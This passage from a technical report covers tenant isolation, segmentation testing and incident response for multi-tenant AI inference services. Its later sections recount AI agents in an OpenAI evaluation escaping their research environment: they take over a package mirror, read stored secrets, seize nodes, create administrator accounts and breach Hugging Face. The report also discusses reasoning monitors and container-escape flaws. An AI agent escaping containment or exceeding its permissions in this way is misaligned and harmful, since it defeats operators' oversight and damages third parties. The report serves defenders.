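Isolating every user's cache reduces reuse, but an operator can limit that loss by sharing only the public part of a prompt. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, suggests adding the salt where prompts begin to differ, and estimates that this keeps 93% of the cache's benefit. This requires the operator to know where the private text starts. Pennas and colleagues let users share a prefix until the pattern of reuse looks suspicious, which allowed up to 70% more reuse than isolating every user.

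Sun and Xiao's system shares one cache among all users and hides its effect by delaying any answer that is ready early until the time it would have been ready without the cache. The attacker's score fell to at most 0.07, or a correct guess about 53.5% of the time, while the service kept about 98% of its throughput. This works only if users can't detect the load caused by other people's requests. Sun and Xiao found no sign that users could do so on the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini services.

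All these defences close the timing leak but leave the tenants' data in one program. They are probably enough for departments of one company. Tenants with no reason to trust each other should have separate engines, because a single memory flaw in a shared engine would expose every tenant's data.

### Pods on the same kernel

Engines in separate pods usually still share a kernel. On a GPU node, they also depend on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPU. While a container is starting, the toolkit runs on the node with high privileges and handles files chosen by whoever built the container image, before some of the container's restrictions are active. A flaw in the toolkit can therefore let an attacker use a malicious image to take control of the node.

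Researchers have found several such mistakes.

| Disclosed | Kind of flaw | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | A file could change between the toolkit's check and its use | A malicious image could take over the node |
| Early 2025 | NVIDIA's fix for the 2024 flaw was incomplete | The same |
| July 2025 | A privileged setup step accepted settings from the image | A malicious image could take over the node |
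| July 2026 | Another gap between a check and a use | An attacker could run code and gain higher privileges |

According to Wiz (2024), the 2024 flaw let an attacker read data in other containers on the same machine. After NVIDIA had fixed it properly, Wiz added that several cloud providers had been vulnerable. At some of them, it said, an attacker could have taken over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by many tenants. The July 2025 flaw, which Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes, was rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) rates the most recent one 8.5, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* reports that version 1.19.1 of the toolkit fixes it.

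To exploit the 2024 and 2025 flaws, an attacker had to control a container image. That is easy on a service that runs customers' own containers, even if its nodes have no internet connection. An attacker who has only taken over a running program, like the one in the upload worker, would need a different flaw, such as one in the kernel. In either case, an attacker who controls the node also controls the network rules it enforces.

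Some sandboxes don't protect against this kind of flaw. gVisor puts its own small kernel between a container and the node's kernel, but the 2024 flaw still let a sandboxed container read the node's files because the toolkit ran on the node. Going from reading files to full control took extra effort on some systems.

A lightweight virtual machine gives each pod its own kernel. If the toolkit runs inside the virtual machine, an attacker who exploits it controls only that machine and needs a second flaw, in the software that runs virtual machines, to reach the node. Wiz recommends at least one barrier this strong between tenants and says containers should not be the only barrier.

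The operator can also choose which pods share a node. If Kubernetes placed the example service's pods at random on four nodes, the upload worker would have a 25% chance of sharing a node with vector store B, and about a 44% chance (1 − 0.75²) of sharing one with at least one of tenant B's two components. The upload worker is the component most exposed to malicious files, but it is also one of the cheapest to isolate, because converting files doesn't require a GPU and the operator can put the worker on an inexpensive node of its own.

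### Time-sharing and partitioning a GPU

Two pods with separate kernels may still use the same GPU. With time-sharing, the GPU switches rapidly between programs, giving each the whole chip in turn. Each program has its own memory addresses, so it can't directly read another program's data. But the programs compete for the same memory and caches. One tenant can use so much memory that another tenant's program fails. It can also estimate how busy the other tenant is from how slowly its own work runs.

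Hardware partitioning divides the chip itself. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU creates up to seven partitions, each with its own processing units, cache and memory. Heavy use by one tenant slows the others much less, and a crash in one partition normally leaves the others running. The partitions still share the chip's power supply and its link to the rest of the machine, and pods on one node also share the GPU driver.

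Time-sharing makes better use of the hardware than partitioning. When tenant B has no requests, tenant A can use the whole chip, whereas with partitioning, tenant B's share would sit unused. Partitions also come in fixed sizes. Seven equal partitions of an 80-gigabyte GPU have about 10 gigabytes each and leave another 10 unused, and a model that needs 12 gigabytes has to take a larger partition. Partitioning is usually worth this loss when tenants don't trust each other, but time-sharing is usually enough for one team's own models.

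Osborne (2026), in *AI’s hidden attack surface*, reports that researchers at the University of Toronto reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in GPU memory. An attacker who could flip a bit in another tenant's memory could ruin a model without reading it or connecting to its server. Error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit, so operators of shared GPUs should keep error correction switched on.

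Encrypting GPU memory protects against only some attackers. Google Cloud offers nodes that encrypt data in memory while a model is running, but warns that this does not stop attacks on the application or attacks by people with authorised access to the node.

### Direct memory transfers between machines

Some models are too large for one machine, and some services process the prompt on one machine and generate the answer on another. The machines then have to exchange a lot of data quickly. An ordinary connection takes every packet through the kernel at both ends, which costs time. Many GPU clusters avoid this with remote direct memory access (RDMA):

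1. The receiving program sets aside an area of memory and registers it with the network card.
2. The program gets a key for that area and sends it to the other machine.
3. The other machine's card sends the data with the key, and the receiving card writes it straight into memory.

The kernel helps set up the transfer but does not handle the data packets, so network policies that the kernel enforces and the node's ordinary firewall don't apply to them.

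The operator has to separate tenants in the network cards and switches instead. On InfiniBand, a central manager assigns each port to one or more numbered partitions. Every packet carries a partition number, and the receiving card drops the packet if its port doesn't belong to that partition. If the cluster uses RDMA over Ethernet, virtual networks or switch rules can separate the tenants.

The software at each end offers little protection if the partitions are set up wrongly. vLLM's documentation describes all traffic between its nodes as insecure by default and advises putting them on an isolated network. PyTorch, which vLLM uses for part of this traffic, sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere, partly to save time.

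Suppose model servers A and B in the example service each grow to two machines, and the operator puts all four machines in one InfiniBand partition. An attacker in either model server can then connect to the other, even though the network policies forbid it. If attacks otherwise travel only from caller to called component, the number of reachable pairs rises from 17 to 21. All four new pairs lead from one tenant's model server to the other tenant's model server or vector store. Giving each tenant its own partition removes these four pairs without slowing the transfers.

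### CosmosEscape

A case from outside AI shows how much an attacker can gain from a shared process. In Azure Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database service, many customers' queries went through the same gateway program. For one query language, the gateway translated each query into code and ran it under restrictions. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* describes how researchers used a query to their own database to get around the restrictions and take control of the gateway.

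Microsoft kept customer databases on separate machines from the gateway that handled queries, but the gateway had to open any database a customer asked for. It used a signing key that could retrieve the main access key of every account in every region. The researchers also found a directory of accounts that an attacker could search by organisation. The researchers could have read and changed any database on the service, including those behind Microsoft Teams and Copilot.

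Customers who had blocked public internet access to their databases were also exposed, because the gateway itself enforced that restriction. Three assumptions behind containment failed together, because the tenants shared a process, that process also enforced the network restriction, and it could use a credential that gave access to everything else.

Wiz reported the flaw on 20 November 2025. Microsoft blocked the researchers' way in within 48 hours but did not finish replacing the underlying design in all regions until July 2026. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) treats this delay, and how little customers could do in the meantime, as more important than the flaw itself. Microsoft found no sign that anyone besides the researchers had used the flaw.

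An inference engine doesn't normally turn prompts into code and run them, so it gives attackers fewer chances than the Cosmos DB gateway did. But an operator who shares an engine can still limit what it can fetch. If the gateway had received a temporary key only for the account whose query it was running, the researchers might have reached the databases of customers using it at the time, but not every database on the service.

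### Isolation levels and their cost in GPUs

Stronger isolation usually leaves more GPU capacity unused. Suppose twelve tenants use fine-tuned variants of the same model. Each copy of the model needs 20 gigabytes of GPU memory, and each tenant's requests would keep an 80-gigabyte GPU busy 10% of the time. Together, the tenants need the computing capacity of 1.2 GPUs. If they all share engines, two GPUs are enough, at 60% use. The table shows what each level of isolation adds, ignoring peaks in demand.

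| Each tenant has its own | What this stops | What tenants still share | GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Leaks through a common prompt cache or batch | Pod's network address, kernel, GPU | 3 (40% in use) |
| Pod | Connections between tenants, if network policies forbid them | Kernel, GPU | 3 (40% in use) |
| Lightweight virtual machine | Takeover of the node through a kernel or toolkit flaw | Node's hardware, sometimes the GPU | 3 with partitioned GPUs, 12 with whole ones (10% in use) |
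| Dedicated node | Attacks through shared hardware in the machine | Kubernetes control plane, fast network | 12 with one GPU per node, 96 with eight (about 1% in use) |
| Cluster | Takeover of the other tenants through the Kubernetes API | Cloud account, sometimes the fast network | As for dedicated nodes, plus separate spares |
| Cloud account | Use of one tenant's cloud credentials against another | The provider's own systems | As for separate clusters |

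In this example, separate pods need only one more GPU than shared engines. The cost rises steeply once every tenant needs a whole GPU, and again if the provider rents out only eight-GPU machines. The numbers are invented, but the large jump would occur in many services with small tenants. A tenant that can keep eight GPUs busy can have a dedicated node at almost no extra cost.

Google Cloud advises companies serving models to several tenants to use dedicated groups of nodes as well as namespaces and network policies. For code written by an AI agent, it recommends gVisor-style sandboxes or lightweight virtual machines. An operator can choose a different level of isolation for each part of the service. In the example service, the upload worker could run in a virtual machine on its own node without a GPU, while the two model servers run in virtual machines with separate partitions of one GPU.

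A high level of isolation protects a tenant only if no shared component bypasses it. Cosmos DB customers had separate cloud accounts, and many had their own network rules, but all their queries went through the same kind of gateway. If tenants A and B had separate clusters but sent their prompts to one shared engine, an attacker who took over that engine could still read both tenants' prompts.

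## Testing a segmented design and isolating a compromised component

The operator of the example service can write all 28 rule entries correctly and still have a flat network if the network plugin does not enforce them. Reading the rules shows only what their author intended. To test the segmentation, the operator can compute which connections the configuration allows, try connections from inside each segment, and compare real traffic with the intended rules.

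### Computing connections from the configuration

Amazon's Reachability Analyzer checks whether one machine in a cloud network could connect to another. It traces a hypothetical packet through the routes, security groups and access lists between them and identifies whatever would block it. Google Cloud's Connectivity Tests does a similar job. For Kubernetes, the open-source NP-Guard tools analyse network policies, and Cyclonus can also test them with real connections.

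A policy analyser for Kubernetes works roughly like this:

1. It reads the files that define the pods, namespaces and policies, and notes every label.
2. For each pod, it collects the policies that select it, keeping incoming and outgoing rules apart.
3. For each ordered pair of pods and each port, it checks whether the sender's outgoing rules and the receiver's incoming rules both allow the connection.
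4. It lists the permitted connections, which the operator compares with the intended ones.

The list for the example service should have fourteen lines. If the operator has written only incoming rules, the stray dash in vector store B's policy adds three lines, which are much easier to notice than the dash. The operator can run the analyser on every proposed change and reject any that connects the two tenants.

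The analyser's result holds only if the plugin enforces every policy and the files match what is running in the cluster. The analyser also doesn't model attack paths through a stolen credential, a shared kernel or a malicious file in the weight store.

### Probing from inside each segment

To test whether the network rules are enforced, an engineer can attempt real connections from a temporary container attached to a running pod. The container shares the pod's network and is subject to the same rules. Starting a new pod with copied labels is riskier, because Kubernetes may treat it as another copy of the component and send it users' requests.

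The example service uses four ports, so trying each of the 56 possible connections on each port takes 224 attempts, of which fourteen should succeed. But a failed attempt doesn't prove that a rule blocked it. If vector store B is restarting, every connection to it fails, and a missing rule goes unnoticed. The engineer should therefore confirm that model server B can reach the store just before testing whether model server A can. Programs may also listen on undeclared ports, and testing all 65,535 TCP ports would take about 3.7 million attempts.

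Testing 97 random pairs, as Dube recommends, takes less work than testing every pair and is enough to estimate how segmented a network is overall. But with 50 tenants, the example service has 10,712 possible connections, so if somebody opened one by mistake, a sample of 97 has less than a 1% chance of including it.

Testing only direct connections also misses indirect routes, such as the package mirror through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet. A better test gives the tester a goal, such as fetching a page from the internet, and lets them choose the route. OpenAI now recommends that organisations continuously use their own AI agents to try to break their most important security guarantees. It is also adding automated probers to its research environment. Akamai, which sells segmentation software, combines segmentation with emulated attacks because rules drift as applications change.

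*COHORT* (2026) applies the same idea to repairs. AI agents propose fixes for an emulated company network, and the system replays the attack and checks that the network's necessary connections still work. Fixes against lateral movement succeeded most often, at 60%. Only 27% succeeded against attackers who smuggled data out in name lookups, because lookups bypass the outbound controls that the agents usually proposed. The example service could have the same gap, since five of its components may query the name service. If that service forwards queries to the internet, an attacker could hide stolen data in the names, and none of the 224 connection attempts would reveal it.

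### Comparing traffic logs with the rules

Cloud providers and some network plugins can record the source, destination and port of each attempted connection, and whether a rule blocked it. The operator can compare each record with the fourteen intended connections. This reveals components that are missing from the analyser's files and connections that no engineer thought to probe.

Logs can't show an open path that nobody has used yet. If a mistake lets model server A connect to vector store B, the logs show nothing wrong until an attacker uses that path. Cloud logs may also miss traffic between pods on the same node, since it may never cross the cloud network. An operator who can run only one check should probably choose probing, because it is the check that exposes rules that have no effect.

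### What the rules cost in speed

Network policies seem to slow a service very little. In *Network Policies in Kubernetes* (2021), Budigiri and colleagues tested the Calico and Cilium plugins and found their overhead low enough for applications that need very fast responses. Dube cites another study in which segmentation added minimal delay and no packet loss. *Implementation of Dynamic Microsegmentation for a Multi-Robot Network* (2026) describes a test with one controller and three robots in which ColorTokens' segmentation product caused no observable slowdown in the robots' control loops. A test on four devices is weak evidence of how a large cluster would perform, but control loops are sensitive to delay.

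The low overhead is plausible because a stateful filter has to check the full rules only when a connection opens. If each check takes 0.1 milliseconds and a user's request opens two connections inside the example service, the checks add 0.2 milliseconds, or 0.01%, to an answer that takes two seconds. Inspecting the content of requests adds far more overhead, as the Meshlib tests of Cilium's proxy showed.

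### Timed attacks on flat and segmented networks

The best-known timing experiment dates from 2020, when Illumio, which sells segmentation software, hired the security company Bishop Fox to attack networks protected by its product. According to Bishop Fox, its testers looked for exposed ports among 100 workloads and moved from one workload to the next until they reached a target database. Illumio changed the possible connections at random after each test so the testers couldn't reuse a route. They attacked the flat, unsegmented network twice so that unfamiliarity with the setup wouldn't inflate its time.

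Bishop Fox's *Efficacy of Micro-Segmentation* compares three increasingly strict designs with the flat network.

| Design | Extra time to reach the database, 100 workloads |
|---|---|
| Least strict | 300% |
| Intermediate | 450% |
| Strictest | 950% |

For the intermediate design, Bishop Fox also puts the time at 8.5 times the flat network's with 500 workloads and 22 times with 1,000. Illumio (2020) included the 22-fold figure in its announcement. The percentages are less precise than they look. Bishop Fox equates 22 times the flat network's time with an increase of 489%, which roughly works out only if "450% more" means 4.5 times as long, not 5.5. The published chart also mixes measurements with extrapolations.

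The exact multiples deserve little weight, because they come from one team and few runs, and the sponsor sells the product. The direction is believable, since the testers found 44% fewer open ports in the strictest design than in the flat network. But these designs delayed the testers without removing the database from the reachable set.

Tests with automated attackers have since given a rough idea of how quickly an attacker can compromise an undefended network. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) used a simulated network of 37 machines in four subnets, joined by a shared firewall server. With no defense in place, an automated attack program reached its goals in about two hours. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI attacker took over 11 of 13 hosts on an undefended company network in 4 hours and 11 minutes.

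In another scenario of the same study, an AI defender had a 30-minute head start. The attacker could still scan every subnet, but it compromised no hosts, and the test ended after 6 hours and 53 minutes. The two scenarios used different networks, and the defender could change more than network rules, so comparing the results doesn't isolate the effect of segmentation. In one run, the attacker took over the monitoring tools because the defender hadn't changed their default passwords. The monitoring system in the example service would be just as valuable to an attacker.

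### Blocked connections as alarms

Default deny limits how far an intruder can spread and makes the intruder easier to notice. The software in the example service never attempts the 42 unnecessary connections, so any attempt is suspicious. An attacker in the upload worker who picks one of its seven neighbours at random has a six in seven chance (about 86%) of trying a blocked connection first. An attacker who knows the design would go straight to the weight store, which the worker is allowed to reach, and trigger no alert.

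Decoys can cover some of that gap. *Resource-aware Cyber Deception for Microservice-based Applications* (Zambianco, Facchinetti and colleagues, 2023) describes decoys that are copies of real components filled with fake data. The application never sends traffic to a decoy, so the operator can treat any connection to it as an attack. The paper's method places a limited number of decoys where they intercept the most attack paths. The operator of the example service could put a fake weight store next to the real one and let the worker connect to both. An attacker who couldn't tell them apart would try the decoy first half the time. The decoy has the same software flaws as the original, so it needs rules that stop it from connecting to anything else.

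Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* says that Hugging Face's defences blocked forged requests for several days and nobody reacted. Security software often logs blocked events as routine information because the block worked. Kaspersky recommends raising their priority when the number of blocked events jumps. For connections between tenants, an operator should investigate even a single attempt, such as model server A trying to reach vector store B.

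Denied requests to the control plane should be treated the same way. Elastic, which sells detection software, matches the stages of the Hugging Face intrusion to alerts, including some for denied Kubernetes requests from unfamiliar programs. It also lists signs of an automated attacker, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded.

### Cutting off a suspect component

If the upload worker triggers such an alarm, an engineer can isolate it by changing its pod's role label from "upload-worker" to "quarantine". The worker's existing policy then no longer selects the pod, which leaves only the namespace's default deny, and the weight store's incoming rule no longer matches it either. Adding a network policy that allows the worker nothing would have no effect, because Kubernetes combines policies by union and the existing policy would still let it connect to the weight store. On clusters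 that support the Admin tier, a deny rule there can isolate the pod without a label change.

Kubernetes will usually replace a missing worker with a new one that has the same flaw, so the engineer has to stop accepting uploads until a fix is ready.

Connections that were already open may survive the change. The operator can break them by clearing the connection-tracking table, pausing the program or, if the connections cross the subnet's border, adding a deny rule to the subnet's access list. To test in advance whether open connections survive, the operator can start a long download from the weight store, quarantine the worker and see whether the download stops.

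If the attacker may have reached the node, the operator has to isolate the whole node, not just the pod. The rule should be set in the cloud network, where someone with administrator access to the node can't undo it. At Hugging Face, the agents controlled eleven nodes and their programs restarted themselves, so deleting pods alone would not have removed them, as Hatagale points out.

The order of the remaining work matters:

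- **Copy the evidence.** On 5 July 2026, OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised mirror when it took the mirror offline. The Hugging Face timeline quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, relies on logs that the company recovered from the agents' outside launchpad while it was stopping them.
- **Revoke credentials after cutting the connections.** An attacker who is still inside can read the replacements. A Kubernetes token tied to a pod normally stays valid until it expires or somebody deletes the pod, so a quarantined pod's token may still work from elsewhere. If the attacker had a signing key, the operator has to replace that too.
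- **Rebuild from clean files.** The weight store may contain files that the worker planted before the alarm, and a fresh model server would load them.

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff stopped six pods that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI also reinstalled the compromised nodes and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage.

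Software can quarantine a component within seconds, but a false alarm then causes an outage. Automatic isolation suits the upload worker, because losing it only delays a few uploads. A person should decide whether to isolate the gateway, because losing it stops the whole service, and an attacker who can provoke false alarms could use automatic quarantine to cause that outage.

### Detection and response in July 2026

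OpenAI had chances to stop its agents well before they reached Hugging Face. An internal team noticed the agents' message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected port scanning in the research environment. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using the package mirror to move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

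Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists both episodes among the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The 27 June alert is more troubling because detection had worked. The agents had taken over the mirror the day before and kept that access until their own traffic crashed it on 4 July. Stopping the run might not have prevented the later escape, which used a different flaw, but it would have prompted a closer look at the mirror eleven days before the agents regained internet access.

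On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, the agents started reading stored secrets at 14:43, took over a node at 15:59 and created an administrator account on the mirror at 16:48. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

| Company | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Port-scan alert, 27 June | Outbound access denied, 20 July | 23 days |
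| OpenAI | Agents back on the internet, 8 July | Next alert, 19 July | 11½ days |
| OpenAI | Alert, 19 July | Responders begin stopping the runs | 5 h 34 min |
| Hugging Face | First file read, 11 July | Agents' last action, 13 July | 57 h 36 min |

Hugging Face ended the intrusion much sooner after it began, although its attackers came from outside and it had no evaluation to switch off. noze reports that the last action came after the security team cut network access. But Hugging Face was also slow to respond to its own signals. According to Hatagale, Hugging Face's software had already combined them into a coherent warning but did not raise the priority or page the on-call team. noze says the signals were not connected, but agrees that nobody raised the priority. The first file read was on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder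 within minutes on any day.

Under OpenAI's new rules, monitors that read its models' reasoning should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Had they followed this timetable on 19 July, they would have paused the runs by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents began reading the secrets. On 27 June, the responders had already established that the activity was real, so the rules would have called for them to pause the work.

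### Does segmentation buy time against an automated attacker?

Segmentation slows an attacker, but the delay helps only if the defenders respond before the attack is finished. Suppose an attack takes one hour after the first alarm on a flat network and four hours on a segmented one. If the defenders take 5 hours and 34 minutes to respond, the attacker finishes first on both networks. If they take two hours, they respond in time only on the segmented network. If automation then makes the attacker ten times faster, the attack on the segmented network takes 24 minutes, and a two-hour response is too late there as well.

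Real intrusions are already close to these speeds. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an attack, recorded by the security company Sysdig in May 2026, in which an AI agent got from a public programming notebook to the contents of a database in under an hour. At Hugging Face, the agents took 3 hours and 46 minutes to get from their first command on a worker to control of a node. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) gives 4 hours and 53 minutes, counting from an earlier foothold. By either count, the agents would have controlled the node before a response as slow as OpenAI's on 19 July.

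Cisco, which sells segmentation products, found in a survey that organisations with full segmentation contained and recovered from breaches in 20 days on average, compared with 29 for the rest. The gap may exist simply because organisations that complete such a project are better run. Either response time would be too slow to help much against an attack that lasts only a few hours.

Automation also shortens some delays more than others. Much of the extra time in Bishop Fox's experiment was probably spent searching, because the testers had fewer open ports to find. A thousand agents can divide up a search and share the results, and a failed attempt barely sets them back. Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." Steps that depend on each other are harder to speed up this way, since an attacker can't reach model server B from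 the weight store before taking over the weight store. Each attempt at a blocked connection can also trigger an alarm, so using a thousand agents gives defenders more chances to notice the attack. With automatic quarantine, the upload worker could lose its last connection seconds after the first of those attempts.
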